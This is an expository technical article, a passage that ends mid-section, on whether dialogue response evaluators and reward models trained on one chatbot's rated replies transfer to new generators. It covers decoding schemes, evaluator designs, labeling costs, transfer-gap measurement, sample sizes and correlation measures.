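# Transfer of dialogue response evaluators to new response generators

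## Response generators, evaluators and the cost of human labels

A dialogue response evaluator is a model that replaces human raters in scoring a chatbot's replies. Developers train it on replies that people have rated, then use it to score unrated ones. The rated replies come from one chatbot with particular settings, but developers eventually want to score replies from a newer model or from the same model with other settings. The evaluator transfers if it still ranks good replies above bad ones after such a change.

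The same language model can produce different replies depending on how a program turns its word probabilities into text. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have finally finished moving into a new flat. Greedy search might give "That's great." Beam search might give "That's great, I hope you like your new flat." Sampling might give "Congratulations! Did the sofa make it up the stairs?" Now suppose an evaluator trained on human ratings of several thousand greedy replies has to rank sampled ones. Greedy replies tend to be short and safe, so the ratings mostly show whether a dull reply fitted its conversation. Sampled replies can be funny, oddly specific or nonsensical, and the ratings contain little about how people score such replies. The evaluator may still rank them correctly, since a reply that ignores the conversation is bad however the program produced it, but this has to be tested.

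### Contexts, response models and decoding schemes

The *context* is the conversation before a response, whether a single message or many turns. A *response model* takes the context and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After each token is chosen, the model assigns probabilities for the next one, until the reply ends. The reply also depends on the *decoding scheme*, the rule for turning these probabilities into text.

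Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search extends several partial replies in parallel and returns the one with the highest overall probability, so its reply can start with a less likely word if the full reply is more likely. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same context can yield different replies. Most practical versions restrict which tokens can be drawn. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable tokens, and top-p or nucleus sampling allows only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p.

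The choice of decoding scheme changes the text considerably. Venkatraman, He and Reitter (2023), in *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?*, generated replies from one fine-tuned GPT-2 model with 13 decoding settings. For each reply they measured how much the surprisal (the negative log probability) varied from token to token. Greedy replies clustered tightly, with nearly every word about as predictable as the next. As k and p grew, the replies spread out toward the more uneven pattern of human writing.

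A *response generator* here means a response model together with its decoding scheme, so changing either one gives a new generator. Even a fairly modest research project can therefore produce many generators. In *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, Zhao, Lala and Kawahara (2020) combined six response models, ranging from early sequence-to-sequence networks to two sizes of GPT-2, with greedy search, plain sampling and nucleus sampling to get 18 generators.

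### Human labels

A *human label* is a person's rating of a response or choice between two responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended text from language models, collected ratings from 1 to 5 and strong or weak preferences between two responses to the same query, with 25 people judging each pair.

A label's meaning depends on the question the raters answered. Sakaeda and Kawahara (2022), in *Generate, Evaluate, and Select*, a study of a Japanese chatbot, asked separately about relevance, interestingness, engagingness and empathy. Zhao and colleagues asked about appropriateness, and also collected some ratings of relevance and grammar for comparison. Appropriateness correlated strongly with relevance (0.91) and only weakly with grammatical correctness (0.37). An evaluator trained on answers to one question can therefore be unsuitable for another, even when the generator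 stays the same.

Raters also disagree with each other. Zhao and colleagues collected 3,600 ratings, four for each of 900 replies, and computed Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.431, and it rose to 0.815 only after they removed 895 outlying ratings, about one per reply. Because of this disagreement, researchers pay several people to rate the same reply, which raises the cost of labeling.

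### Pointwise and pairwise evaluators

A *pointwise* evaluator scores each response by itself. A *pairwise* evaluator takes two responses to the same context and returns a preference. The two are comparable because two pointwise scores also imply a preference. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) converts pointwise scores to preferences this way before computing accuracy.

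Many current pairwise evaluators are general language models that write out their verdict, usually called *judges*. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), the prompt shows a judge one request and two responses and asks for a short justification, then a final line reading A, B or tie. The order of the responses can change the verdict, so Han and Kim ran every comparison in both orders and counted it as a tie if the two runs favoured different chatbots. For their five judges, the two runs gave the same outcome in 78 to 89 percent of comparisons. In the rest, the runs favoured different chatbots or only one of them gave a tie.

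Developers can also train a pointwise evaluator on pairwise labels. The standard method, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set it out, is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a context $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and turns the scores into the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

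Training adjusts the evaluator to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If one response scores one point higher than another, the formula gives it a 73 percent chance of being chosen. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every response in one context would not change these probabilities. The scores can therefore be reliably compared only between responses to the same context. People would not necessarily prefer a reply that scores 4 in one conversation to a reply that scores 3 in another.

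### Two designs with formulas

Before trained evaluators, researchers often counted the words that a generated reply shared with a *reference response*, a human-written reply to the same context. This failed for dialogue because one context allows many good replies with no words in common. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a suggestion to see a film, which one person might accept eagerly and another might turn down for something more active.

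Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, replaced word counts with a trained evaluator called ADEM. It still uses the reference response, but compares meanings as far as vectors can represent them. A recurrent neural network, which reads text word by word, converts the context, the reference response and the generated response into vectors $\mathbf{c}$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$. The score is then

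$$\text{score}(c, r, \hat{r}) = \frac{\mathbf{c}^{\top} M \hat{\mathbf{r}} + \mathbf{r}^{\top} N \hat{\mathbf{r}} - \alpha}{\beta}$$

The first product is large when the response vector, after multiplication by the matrix $M$, points the same way as the context vector. The second does the same for the reference response with the matrix $N$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ bring the initial predictions into the range from 1 to 5. Both matrices start out as the identity, which leaves vectors unchanged, and training then adjusts them to minimise

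$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\text{score}(c_i, r_i, \hat{r}_i) - \text{human}_i\right]^2 + \gamma \lVert \theta \rVert_2$$

where $\text{human}_i$ is the human rating of response $i$, $\theta$ stands for the two matrices, and the last term discourages extreme values in them.

Lowe and colleagues first trained the network that makes the vectors as part of a dialogue model, which needs conversations but no ratings. They then shrank the vectors to 50 numbers each and kept the network fixed. They used the 2,872 ratings in the training set to fit only the two matrices, which at that size hold 5,000 numbers in total. ADEM's scores followed human ratings much better than word overlap did. However, when an evaluator trained with squared error cannot tell replies apart, its safest prediction is the average rating for all of them. In a later test by Zhao and colleagues, ADEM's scores had a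 standard deviation of 0.51, against 1.42 for the human ratings of the same replies.

Zhao and colleagues put much of this bunching down to the reference response, and removed it. There is a more practical reason to do so as well: in a live conversation no human-written reply exists to compare with. Their evaluator starts from RoBERTa, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, and reads the context and the response together:

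$$\mathbf{d} = \text{RoBERTa}([c; \hat{r}]; \varphi) \qquad \text{score}(c, \hat{r}) = 4 \cdot \text{MLP}(\mathbf{d}; \theta) + 1$$

RoBERTa encodes the joined text as one vector $\mathbf{d}$. The MLP, a small neural network, turns that vector into a number between 0 and 1, and the rest of the formula converts it to the raters' scale, so that 0.65 becomes 3.6. Training has two stages. In the first, the evaluator learns to distinguish the true next line of a conversation from a line taken from elsewhere, which requires no human ratings. In the second, it trains on rated replies. Zhao and colleagues used 720 and found that around 100 worked nearly as well.

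ADEM encodes the context and response separately and combines them only at the end, by multiplying the resulting vectors. RoBERTa can relate individual words of the response to individual words of the context, and training can adjust all of its parameters ($\varphi$) along with those of the small network ($\theta$). These differences probably explain much of RoBERTa's better agreement with human ratings. They also make it much easier for training to fit patterns specific to the generator that produced the rated replies, which is a reason to test whether the evaluator transfers to new generators.

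Sakaeda and Kawahara built their evaluators the same way, using the language model BERT. They trained each one on 4,000 human-written replies from Twitter and 4,000 replies from the generator it would later score. Researchers call this use *in-domain* because the replies being scored come from the same source as the training labels. Scoring replies from a different source is *out-of-domain*.

### Comparing generators, selecting replies, training a generator

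People use evaluators for three purposes, and an error that ruins one of them can be harmless in another.

To compare response generators, a developer averages the scores of many replies from each, or counts wins, to produce a *system-level ranking* of the generators. Errors on single replies matter little if they affect all generators alike, because they average out. But a bias toward one generator's style persists no matter how many replies the developer scores.

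Han and Kim's data show both situations. They had five judges decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Agreement with the individual human votes was low for every judge, with a median kappa of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. (A single vote is noisy, so even an excellent judge would fall well short of 1.) The judges differed greatly in how they ordered the nine chatbots. The rank correlations imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put two of the 36 possible pairs in the opposite order from the human votes, while GPT-6 Luna reversed 15. On the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, Haiku needed 25 verdicts to reproduce the human direction reliably in 22. Luna did not do so in 16 of the 23, with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Luna also favoured Anthropic's chatbots strongly compared with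 the human voters, a bias that more verdicts cannot correct.

*Best-of-n selection* means generating n responses to one context and sending the one that the evaluator scores highest. Sakaeda and Kawahara's system produced seven candidates: one by greedy search, one by beam search and five by sampling. In one example, where a user writes about loving Taiwanese tea, the evaluator gave a beam-search reply 3.6 and two sampled replies 3.8 and 3.9. Sakaeda and Kawahara also thought the highest-scoring reply was the best. The choice would be the same if all these scores were a full point too high, but an error of 0.2 in one of the top two scores could have changed it.

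So selection depends on whether the evaluator can make fine distinctions among the top candidates for a single context. If the candidates come from several decoding schemes, the evaluator must also treat the schemes evenly. In Sakaeda and Kawahara's system, the winner came from greedy search 12 percent of the time, from beam search 15 percent, and from one of the five samples 73 percent. Picking at random from the seven candidates would give about 14, 14 and 71 percent, so the evaluator showed no large preference for any scheme. Raising n makes a very good reply more likely to be among the candidates, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that it also makes it easier to find a reply that scores well only because the evaluator is wrong about it.

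In the remaining use, the scores train a generator, and the evaluator then goes by the name of *reward model*. The training procedure samples replies from the generator, scores them, and shifts the generator's probabilities toward the replies with high scores. One might think that a perfect ranking would settle the matter here too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved otherwise. What also counts is how far apart the reward model places the replies that the generator is likely to produce, which they measure by the variance of the scores:

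$$\text{Var}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right)^2\right]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent replies by the generator to the same context $x$. If the variance is tiny, the training signal nearly vanishes. Their lower limit on the training time scales as the variance to the power of minus one third, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the limit ten times longer. For example, a reward model might give three likely replies 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and gibberish −1. It is as good for best-of-n selection as a model that spreads the same three replies from 0.1 to 0.9 in the same order, but it is much worse for training, because this generator hardly ever produces gibberish and so hardly ever gets a clear signal.

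The variance depends on the generator as well as on the reward model. Razin and colleagues show that, as a result, a reward model that works well for one generator can be nearly useless for another, even if it ranks responses perfectly.

Experiments by Malik and colleagues point the same way. They scored reward models on a benchmark of correct and incorrect responses. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection. When they used 17 reward models to train a generator, the score only roughly identified the weakest ones. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good generators. Some of the highest scorers did badly, typically because Malik and colleagues had built them from a different base model than the generator. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a reward model is suitable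 for all three uses.

### What it would cost to label every generator

The simple way to avoid the transfer problem is to collect new labels for every new generator. Sakaeda and Kawahara did this for their two generators, one that varied the decoding scheme and one that varied the purpose of the reply, such as advice or a question. For engagingness, five people rated each of 4,000 replies per generator, or 20,000 ratings per generator. At that rate, the 18 generators of Zhao and colleagues would need 360,000 ratings. Zhao and colleagues collected 3,600, covering all 18 generators plus human-written and randomly chosen replies.

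Prolific's *What is your pricing?* currently recommends paying people recruited for online studies at least $12 an hour. Prolific adds a fee of one third for universities and non-profits, bringing the total to $16 an hour. Companies pay a higher fee, for a total of about $17.14. Venkatraman and colleagues found that people needed slightly under two and a half minutes to read a conversation and rate four replies on three qualities each. That is about 12.5 seconds per rating, or 5.6 cents at $16 an hour. Each rating takes longer if a study asks only one question per reply, because people still have to do the same reading. If reading took all the time, each rating would take 37.5 seconds and cost 16.7 cents.

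Actual costs reported in 2026 fall in a similar range. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues paid $416 on Prolific to have 5,000 short German TikTok comments labelled for hostility to immigrants. Several people labelled some of the comments, which brought the total to 8,150 judgments at 5.1 cents each. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of £0.41 for each example labelled by three crowdworkers, or nearly 14 pence per label, for the more detailed task of marking which opinions a text expresses about which aspects of its subject.

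| Basis for the price | One rating | One generator (20,000 ratings) | 18 generators (360,000 ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific's recommended pay with academic fee, 12.5 seconds per rating | $0.056 | $1,100 | $20,000 |
| The same, 37.5 seconds per rating | $0.167 | $3,300 | $60,000 |
| Paid by Hakimi and colleagues | $0.051 | $1,000 | $18,400 |
| Paid in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | £0.137 | £2,700 | £49,200 |

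The ratings used to train ADEM and the evaluator of Zhao and colleagues came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*, the service closed permanently on September 30, 2026, so older price lists are no longer much use. Anyone who wants to extend those datasets has to find raters elsewhere, and the standard of human judgment may then change along with the generator.

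At about $1,000 per generator, a large company could pay for ratings of all 18, but 18 is a small number. Applying the 13 decoding settings of Venkatraman and colleagues to the six response models of Zhao and colleagues would produce 78 generators, which would need 1.56 million ratings costing at least $87,000 on the faster Prolific estimate. Those ratings would cover only one quality, in one language, for models that would soon be out of date. Lowe and colleagues were describing this problem when they called human evaluation too expensive and slow for every combination of a model's settings.

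Collecting new human ratings for each generator is impractical during training, because every update changes the probabilities and so by definition produces a new generator. A run of 1,000 updates with 20,000 ratings after each would need 20 million ratings, or about $1.1 million. The delay would be a bigger problem than the expense. The crowdworker studies in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* took up to two days each, and at two days per update the run would last more than five years. Best-of-n selection in a live chat has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the candidates are generated only after the user writes, and the user would have to wait for them to be rated.

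Language models offer much cheaper labels. Hakimi and colleagues paid about a tenth of a cent per comment for labels from GPT-5.2, and classifiers trained on a large number of these beat classifiers trained on the human labels. But a language model that labels replies is itself an evaluator, so researchers still need human labels to check whether its scores match people's on the generator being evaluated. Hakimi and colleagues kept 1,200 human-labeled comments for their tests for much the same reason.

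Sakaeda and Kawahara paid for two full sets of labels, but wrote that using human evaluations for each generator was "not practical". So they also tried selecting replies with evaluators trained on replies from a different source, and the system still beat its baselines.

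## Designing a test of transfer

Beating a baseline shows that an evaluator trained on another generator's replies is useful. Someone deciding whether to pay for new labels also needs to know how much better an evaluator trained on the new generator's replies would be. At a minimum, both evaluators must score the same test replies to measure this difference.

### The procedure

The developer first needs to specify which generators to compare and how the evaluator will be used. Suppose the existing labels cover generator A, and the developer wants to score replies from generator B. If B differs from A only in its decoding scheme, the developer can attribute any drop in the evaluator's performance to decoding. If B also has a larger response model, the developer can still learn whether the old evaluator works for B, but not which change caused the drop. The intended use determines which replies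 to collect and which score to report, such as a correlation or the share of correct choices. A test for best-of-n selection needs several replies to each context. A test of system-level ranking needs more than two generators, because an evaluator could order two correctly half the time by guessing.

The developer next chooses contexts, which should resemble the conversations where the evaluator will be used, and divides them into training and test contexts before generating any responses. Both generators then reply to every context. The division matters because an evaluator can be more accurate on contexts it saw in training. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem. One judge succeeded 79 percent of the time on new answers to problems from its training set, but only 70 percent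 of the time on problems from outside it.

A developer who drops a context for one generator has to drop it for the other too. Singh and colleagues could only use problems that a generator solved in some, but not all, of its 20 attempts. This excluded many hard problems for weak generators and many easy ones for strong generators. They kept only the problems that remained for both groups, because otherwise the two test sets would have differed in their problems as well as their generators.

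The same people should then rate both generators' replies, answering the same question about each reply, in mixed order and without knowing which generator produced it.

The developer then trains one evaluator on A's replies and another on B's, with the same base model and the same number of labels. The developer can choose settings such as the learning rate as Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) did in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, using only validation data from the same source as the training data. This matches the real situation, where a developer who reuses an old evaluator has no labels from B to tune it on.

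Training also involves chance. Lowe and colleagues reported two versions of ADEM that each used a random three quarters of the training labels. Their rank correlations with human scores on the test set were 0.408 and 0.378. A difference of 0.03 between two evaluators may therefore be due to chance, so it is safer to train several per generator and average their results.

Finally, every evaluator scores every test reply, and the results go into a table with one row per training source and one column per test generator. The numbers here are invented, and stand for correlations with human scores:

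| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Trained on B | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| No training on human labels | 0.31 | 0.44 |

### The transfer gap

On replies from B, the old evaluator scores 0.62 and an evaluator trained on B scores 0.74. The usual test of transfer does not show this 0.12 gap because it only compares the old evaluator's results on old and new replies. Those results, in the top row, rise from 0.60 to 0.62, so the evaluator seems to have lost nothing.

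Both comparisons are arithmetically correct. Suppose A uses greedy search and B samples from the same response model. The greedy replies are bland and about equally good, so they are hard to rank. Some of the sampled replies are nonsense, and even a mediocre evaluator can rank those last. The old evaluator can reach 0.62 this way even if it is poor at telling a funny reply from an odd one.

To separate the two effects, write $S_{A \to B}$ for the score on B's test replies of an evaluator trained on A. The *transfer gap* $G$ compares two evaluators on one test set, while the usual comparison $D$ follows one evaluator across two test sets:

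$$G = S_{B \to B} - S_{A \to B} \qquad D = S_{A \to A} - S_{A \to B}$$

Adding and subtracting $S_{B \to B}$ in the second formula gives

$$D = G + \left(S_{A \to A} - S_{B \to B}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the two evaluators' scores on their own generators. It depends mostly on how hard each generator's replies are to rank, and it does not measure transfer. In the invented example it is 0.60 − 0.74 = −0.14, so $D$ is 0.12 − 0.14 = −0.02, and the easier test set hides the whole loss. A harder test set has the opposite effect and makes an evaluator that transfers well appear to fail.

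Calderon and colleagues set out this identity for language models in general, calling $D$ the source drop and $G$ the target drop. They measured both in more than 14,000 changes of domain, such as from book reviews to airline reviews. For models trained on the source domain, the bracketed term accounted for 27 to 96 percent of the variation in $D$ and 2 to 60 percent of the variation in $G$, depending on the task. None of their seven tasks was dialogue evaluation, but the identity holds for any score. They recommend reporting both drops, or $G$ if only one is available.

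The choice between $D$ and $G$ can reverse a conclusion about which judge transfers better. Singh and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter judge on answers from weak generators, once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which imitates correct verdicts, and once with direct preference optimization (DPO), which contrasts correct verdicts with incorrect ones. They tested both versions on answers from weak and strong generators. From weak to strong answers, accuracy fell by 4.0 percentage points for the SFT judge and only 1.6 for the DPO judge, so the DPO judge transferred better by $D$. But retraining on strong answers improved accuracy on those answers by 2.0 points for the SFT judge and 4.3 for the DPO judge, so by $G$ the old training data held the DPO judge back more.

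If every generator serves as both source and target, $D$ and $G$ have the same average. In the invented table, $D$ is −0.02 from A to B and 0.19 from B to A, while $G$ is 0.12 and 0.05, so both average 0.085. Either measure can therefore support a general claim about how well evaluators transfer if the table is complete, but a developer planning a particular change of generator needs $G$.

A small or negative gap supports reusing an evaluator only if the scores themselves are reasonably high. Calderon and colleagues give a hypothetical model that scores 75 in a new domain where a model trained for that domain scores 70, so reusing the first model makes sense. But if a reused evaluator and one trained for the new generator both had a correlation of 0.10 with human scores, the gap would be zero and neither would be useful.

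Measuring $G$ requires training labels from B, which the developer hoped not to buy. It makes more sense to run the full test once, on a change that resembles the expected later ones, than to repeat it for every new generator. For later generators, a smaller set of test labels and a check on difficulty can give a rough answer.

### Checking difficulty with an untrained evaluator

The bottom row of the table is that check. Its scores can come from a general language model given only instructions, or from an evaluator like that of Zhao and colleagues before it trains on human ratings. Since this evaluator has not been trained on ratings of A or B, a change in its score between columns suggests a change in difficulty. In the invented table, its score is 0.13 higher on B than on A. The evaluator trained on A gains only 0.02. The difference between these gains is 0.11, close to the true gap of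 0.12, though real results will seldom agree so well.

In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the same 8-billion-parameter model without judge training picked the correct answer 33.8 percent of the time on weak generators' answers and 29.1 percent on strong ones. This 4.7-point drop is slightly larger than the 4.0-point drop for the judge with supervised fine-tuning, so difficulty alone could explain the judge's drop. But retraining still gained 2.0 points, so this comparison would have missed a small transfer gap.

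One reason is that the untrained model was barely better than guessing. Singh and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Near that floor, harder answers cannot lower the score much further. ADEM is an extreme case, because its scores had a rank correlation of −0.09 with the human scores before any training on ratings. If an evaluator has no skill on any generator's replies, its scores can't show which replies are harder.

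The untrained evaluator may also happen to prefer one generator's style. Using two or three untrained evaluators from different developers makes this easier to notice. Measuring agreement between the human raters also helps, because if they agree less about B's replies than about A's, no evaluator can be expected to match their ratings of B's replies as closely.

### Leaving one generator out

With three or more generators, a developer can run a *leave-one-generator-out* test, which needs fewer labels than the full table. The developer trains an evaluator on labels from every generator except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each generator. This takes fewer labels because each label helps to train more than one evaluator. Zhao and colleagues used 720 rated replies per evaluator, so a full table for their 18 generators would need 12,960. A leave-one-generator-out test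 would need about 770, or 43 per generator, since 17 generators would then supply 731 replies for training each evaluator.

Removing a generator also shrinks the training set, which makes the evaluator worse regardless of which replies are removed. The test therefore needs a control evaluator that loses the same number of labels, chosen at random from all the generators. Both evaluators then score the test replies of the generator left out, and the difference in their accuracy shows how much worse an evaluator does without labels from that generator.

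Lowe and colleagues used this design with four sources of replies and trained a control with a random quarter of the labels removed, but they reported the control's correlation only for the whole test set. Their results for each left-out source therefore have no matching baseline, so a low correlation for a source could come from the missing labels or from replies that are hard to score anyway.

The gap from this design differs from $G$ because the control trains on a mixture of generators. With four equal sources, a quarter of its labels come from the new generator, and with 18, about one in 18 do. As the number of generators grows, the control becomes more like the evaluator it is supposed to check. The gap therefore measures what a few labels from the new generator would add to a varied collection, and a full set might add much more.

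The generators kept in the training data also matter. If a developer leaves out the larger GPT-2 with nucleus sampling but keeps the smaller GPT-2 with nucleus sampling and the larger one with greedy search, the evaluator has trained on replies from generators closely related to the one being tested. To test transfer to a new response model, the developer should leave out that model with all its decoding schemes. To test transfer to a new decoding scheme, the developer should leave out that scheme for every response model. With six models and three schemes, the control loses a sixth of its labels in the first case and a third in the second.

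### What to hold fixed

Comparing two evaluators on the same test set controls for the test's difficulty, but not for differences in how the two sets of training labels were produced. Some of these differences exaggerate the transfer gap, and others hide it.

If A's training replies come from casual chat and B's from customer service, the evaluator trained on B is also trained on customer-service contexts. This improves its performance on B's test set beyond the benefit of exposure to B's style, so the measured gap is too large. Having both generators reply to the same contexts, as in the procedure, avoids this problem.

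Using different raters for A's and B's replies inflates the gap in the same way, because the evaluator trained on B learns the habits of the people whose ratings it must predict. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) notes that trained experts usually agree with each other more than crowdworkers do, and that even one person's scores can vary with mood. It is therefore risky to have A's replies rated in spring and B's in autumn, even by the same people.

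According to a retrospective by one of ADEM's creators on the site ML Retrospectives, the team tried the evaluator on an earlier set of rated Twitter replies and found no correlation with the human scores. The raters of the earlier set were computer science students instead of crowdworkers, and the data collection procedure was different too. The team attributed the result to these differences and left it out of the paper. They may have been right, but nobody could tell because several things had changed at once. The retrospective calls the result a red flag that deserved more attention.

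The wording of the rating question has a similar effect. When Lowe and colleagues asked people how specific a response was to its context, agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.12. They then asked how common the response was, with clearer examples, and kappa rose to 0.31. Mehri and colleagues also found that studies have no standard set of questions and rate much the same quality under different names, such as fluency, readability or grammaticality. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for documenting human ratings, has fields for the number and kind of raters. Anyone who may add another generator later should keep these details and the exact question.

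Unequal amounts of training data usually hide a gap, because the old generator tends to have more labels. When Lowe and colleagues cut ADEM's training data to a quarter, its rank correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.33. If the evaluator trained on the new generator, B, lost as much correlation from having fewer labels, a real gap of 0.08 could disappear. The unequal comparison is appropriate when a developer must choose between, say, 5,000 old labels and 500 new ones, but it measures which dataset is more useful and provides little evidence about transfer.

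Tests of pairwise evaluators need two more precautions, both of which Singh and colleagues took. They drew the two answers in each pair from the same generator, so that a judge could not learn to recognise the better generator's style instead of the better answer. They also never used a judge's base model as a generator, because language models can recognise and favour their own responses.

### How many replies to label

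A test with too few replies will often miss a real difference. *Statistical power* is the probability of detecting a difference that exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65 percent of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A test that asks 100 people detects this preference more than 80 percent of the time, while a test that asks 25 detects it about 30 percent of the time.

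To check whether an evaluator orders two generators correctly, the developer first has to know which one people prefer. Let $\delta$ be the smallest difference in average rating that matters and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the human scores. The number of replies needed from each generator is then approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to 80 percent power. Assume a standard deviation of 1.42 on the scale from 1 to 5, as in the data of Zhao and colleagues. To detect a difference of 0.2 points, the developer needs $2 \times 7.84 \times 2.02 / 0.04$, or about 790 replies from each generator. Halving the difference to 0.1 would quadruple the number.

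This is far more than most studies collect. Of the experiments that Card and colleagues surveyed from one 2019 conference, 69 percent used ratings of 100 items or fewer. With 100 replies from each generator, the power to detect a difference of 0.2 points under the same assumptions is only about 17 percent. The few significant results also overstate the difference, because the observed difference has to reach about 0.39 points to be significant, nearly twice the true value. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found similarly low power for human ratings of summaries. For systems one to two points apart on a word-overlap score, power was about 20 percent with 100 items and 50 percent with 500.

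Rating both generators on the same contexts reduces the number. Some contexts are hard to answer well, such as a message that makes little sense, and both generators tend to get low ratings on them. Comparing the two replies within each context cancels this shared part. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the human scores of the two generators' replies to the same context, the number of contexts needed is

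$$n_{\text{paired}} = n\,(1 - \rho)$$

If the scores have a correlation of 0.3, about 550 contexts are enough, and at 0.5 about 395 are. If the scores are uncorrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of contexts needed, but it still keeps the contexts the same.

These figures are closer to a minimum than a safe target. The formula treats ratings from 1 to 5 as evenly spaced numbers, which *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, notes makes differences even harder to detect. The formula also ignores differences between raters. If every rater scores both generators, a rater's general strictness cancels out, but a preference for one generator's style does not, so having a few people rate thousands of replies is a poor design. Card and colleagues recommend using simulation to account for differences between raters. The developer generates thousands of sets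 of artificial ratings with plausible differences between raters and between items, runs the planned statistical test on each set, and counts how often it detects the difference between generators.

The transfer gap needs its own sample-size calculation because it compares evaluators instead of generators. By a standard approximation, distinguishing the correlations of 0.62 and 0.74 in the invented example with 80 percent power takes about 310 test replies from B. Distinguishing 0.69 from 0.74 would take about 1,500. The approximation assumes a separate sample for each evaluator, but here both score the same replies, so fewer will usually be enough.

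When two pairwise evaluators are tested, only the comparisons that one gets right and the other gets wrong provide information about the difference in their accuracy. If their accuracy differs by 4 percentage points and they are both right or both wrong in 80 percent of comparisons, the test needs about 980 comparisons. If they are both right or both wrong in 90 percent, about 490 are enough.

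## Measuring whether the ranking holds

Each cell in a transfer table shows how well an evaluator agrees with people, as a number that depends heavily on how the developer calculates it. On the same eight replies, an evaluator's correlation with human scores can be 0.83 by one calculation and zero by another. The number can also change with the mix of replies in the test, even if the evaluator stays the same.

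### Pearson, Spearman and pairwise accuracy

Suppose reply $i$ has the human score $h_i$ and the evaluator score $s_i$, and the averages are $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{s}$. The *Pearson correlation* is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar{h})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Adding a point to every evaluator score doesn't change it, but a single extreme reply can. In an invented example from Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, one extreme point is enough to bring the Pearson correlation of a noisy evaluator to 0.99. A whole generator can have this effect too. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) cites earlier research in machine translation, where one outlying system distorted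 the correlation between systems' average scores. (Researchers in that field have tested automatic scores against human ones for many years, so much of the evidence on measures comes from there.)

The *Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. It is 1 whenever the evaluator puts the replies in the right order, even if its scores are unevenly spaced.

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of reply pairs that the evaluator orders the same way people do. Without ties, random guessing gets 50 percent. But human scores often tie, especially when the replies are good. In the English-to-German data of Deutsch and colleagues, people gave both translations of a sentence the same score in 53 percent of pairs. Deutsch and colleagues therefore count a pair as correct if the evaluator and the people order it the same way or if both score it as a tie.

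This penalizes an evaluator that gives scores with many decimal places, because it almost never produces a tie. Deutsch and colleagues solve this by treating score differences below a threshold as ties and choosing the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. In a transfer test, the developer should choose the threshold using the old generator's replies, as with any other setting.

### Pooled and within-generator correlation

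The next choice is which replies to compare with each other. In this invented dataset, people clearly prefer generator B to generator A, and two evaluators, P and Q, score four replies from each:

| Generator | Human score | Evaluator P | Evaluator Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| A | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| A | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
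| B | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

P has a *pooled correlation* of 0.83, calculated over all eight replies, and orders 22 of the 28 pairs correctly (79 percent). Its *within-generator correlation*, calculated over A's replies or B's replies alone, is exactly zero. Within each generator it orders three of the six pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. P has learned only to rank B's replies above A's, which an evaluator could do by counting words if B's replies are longer.

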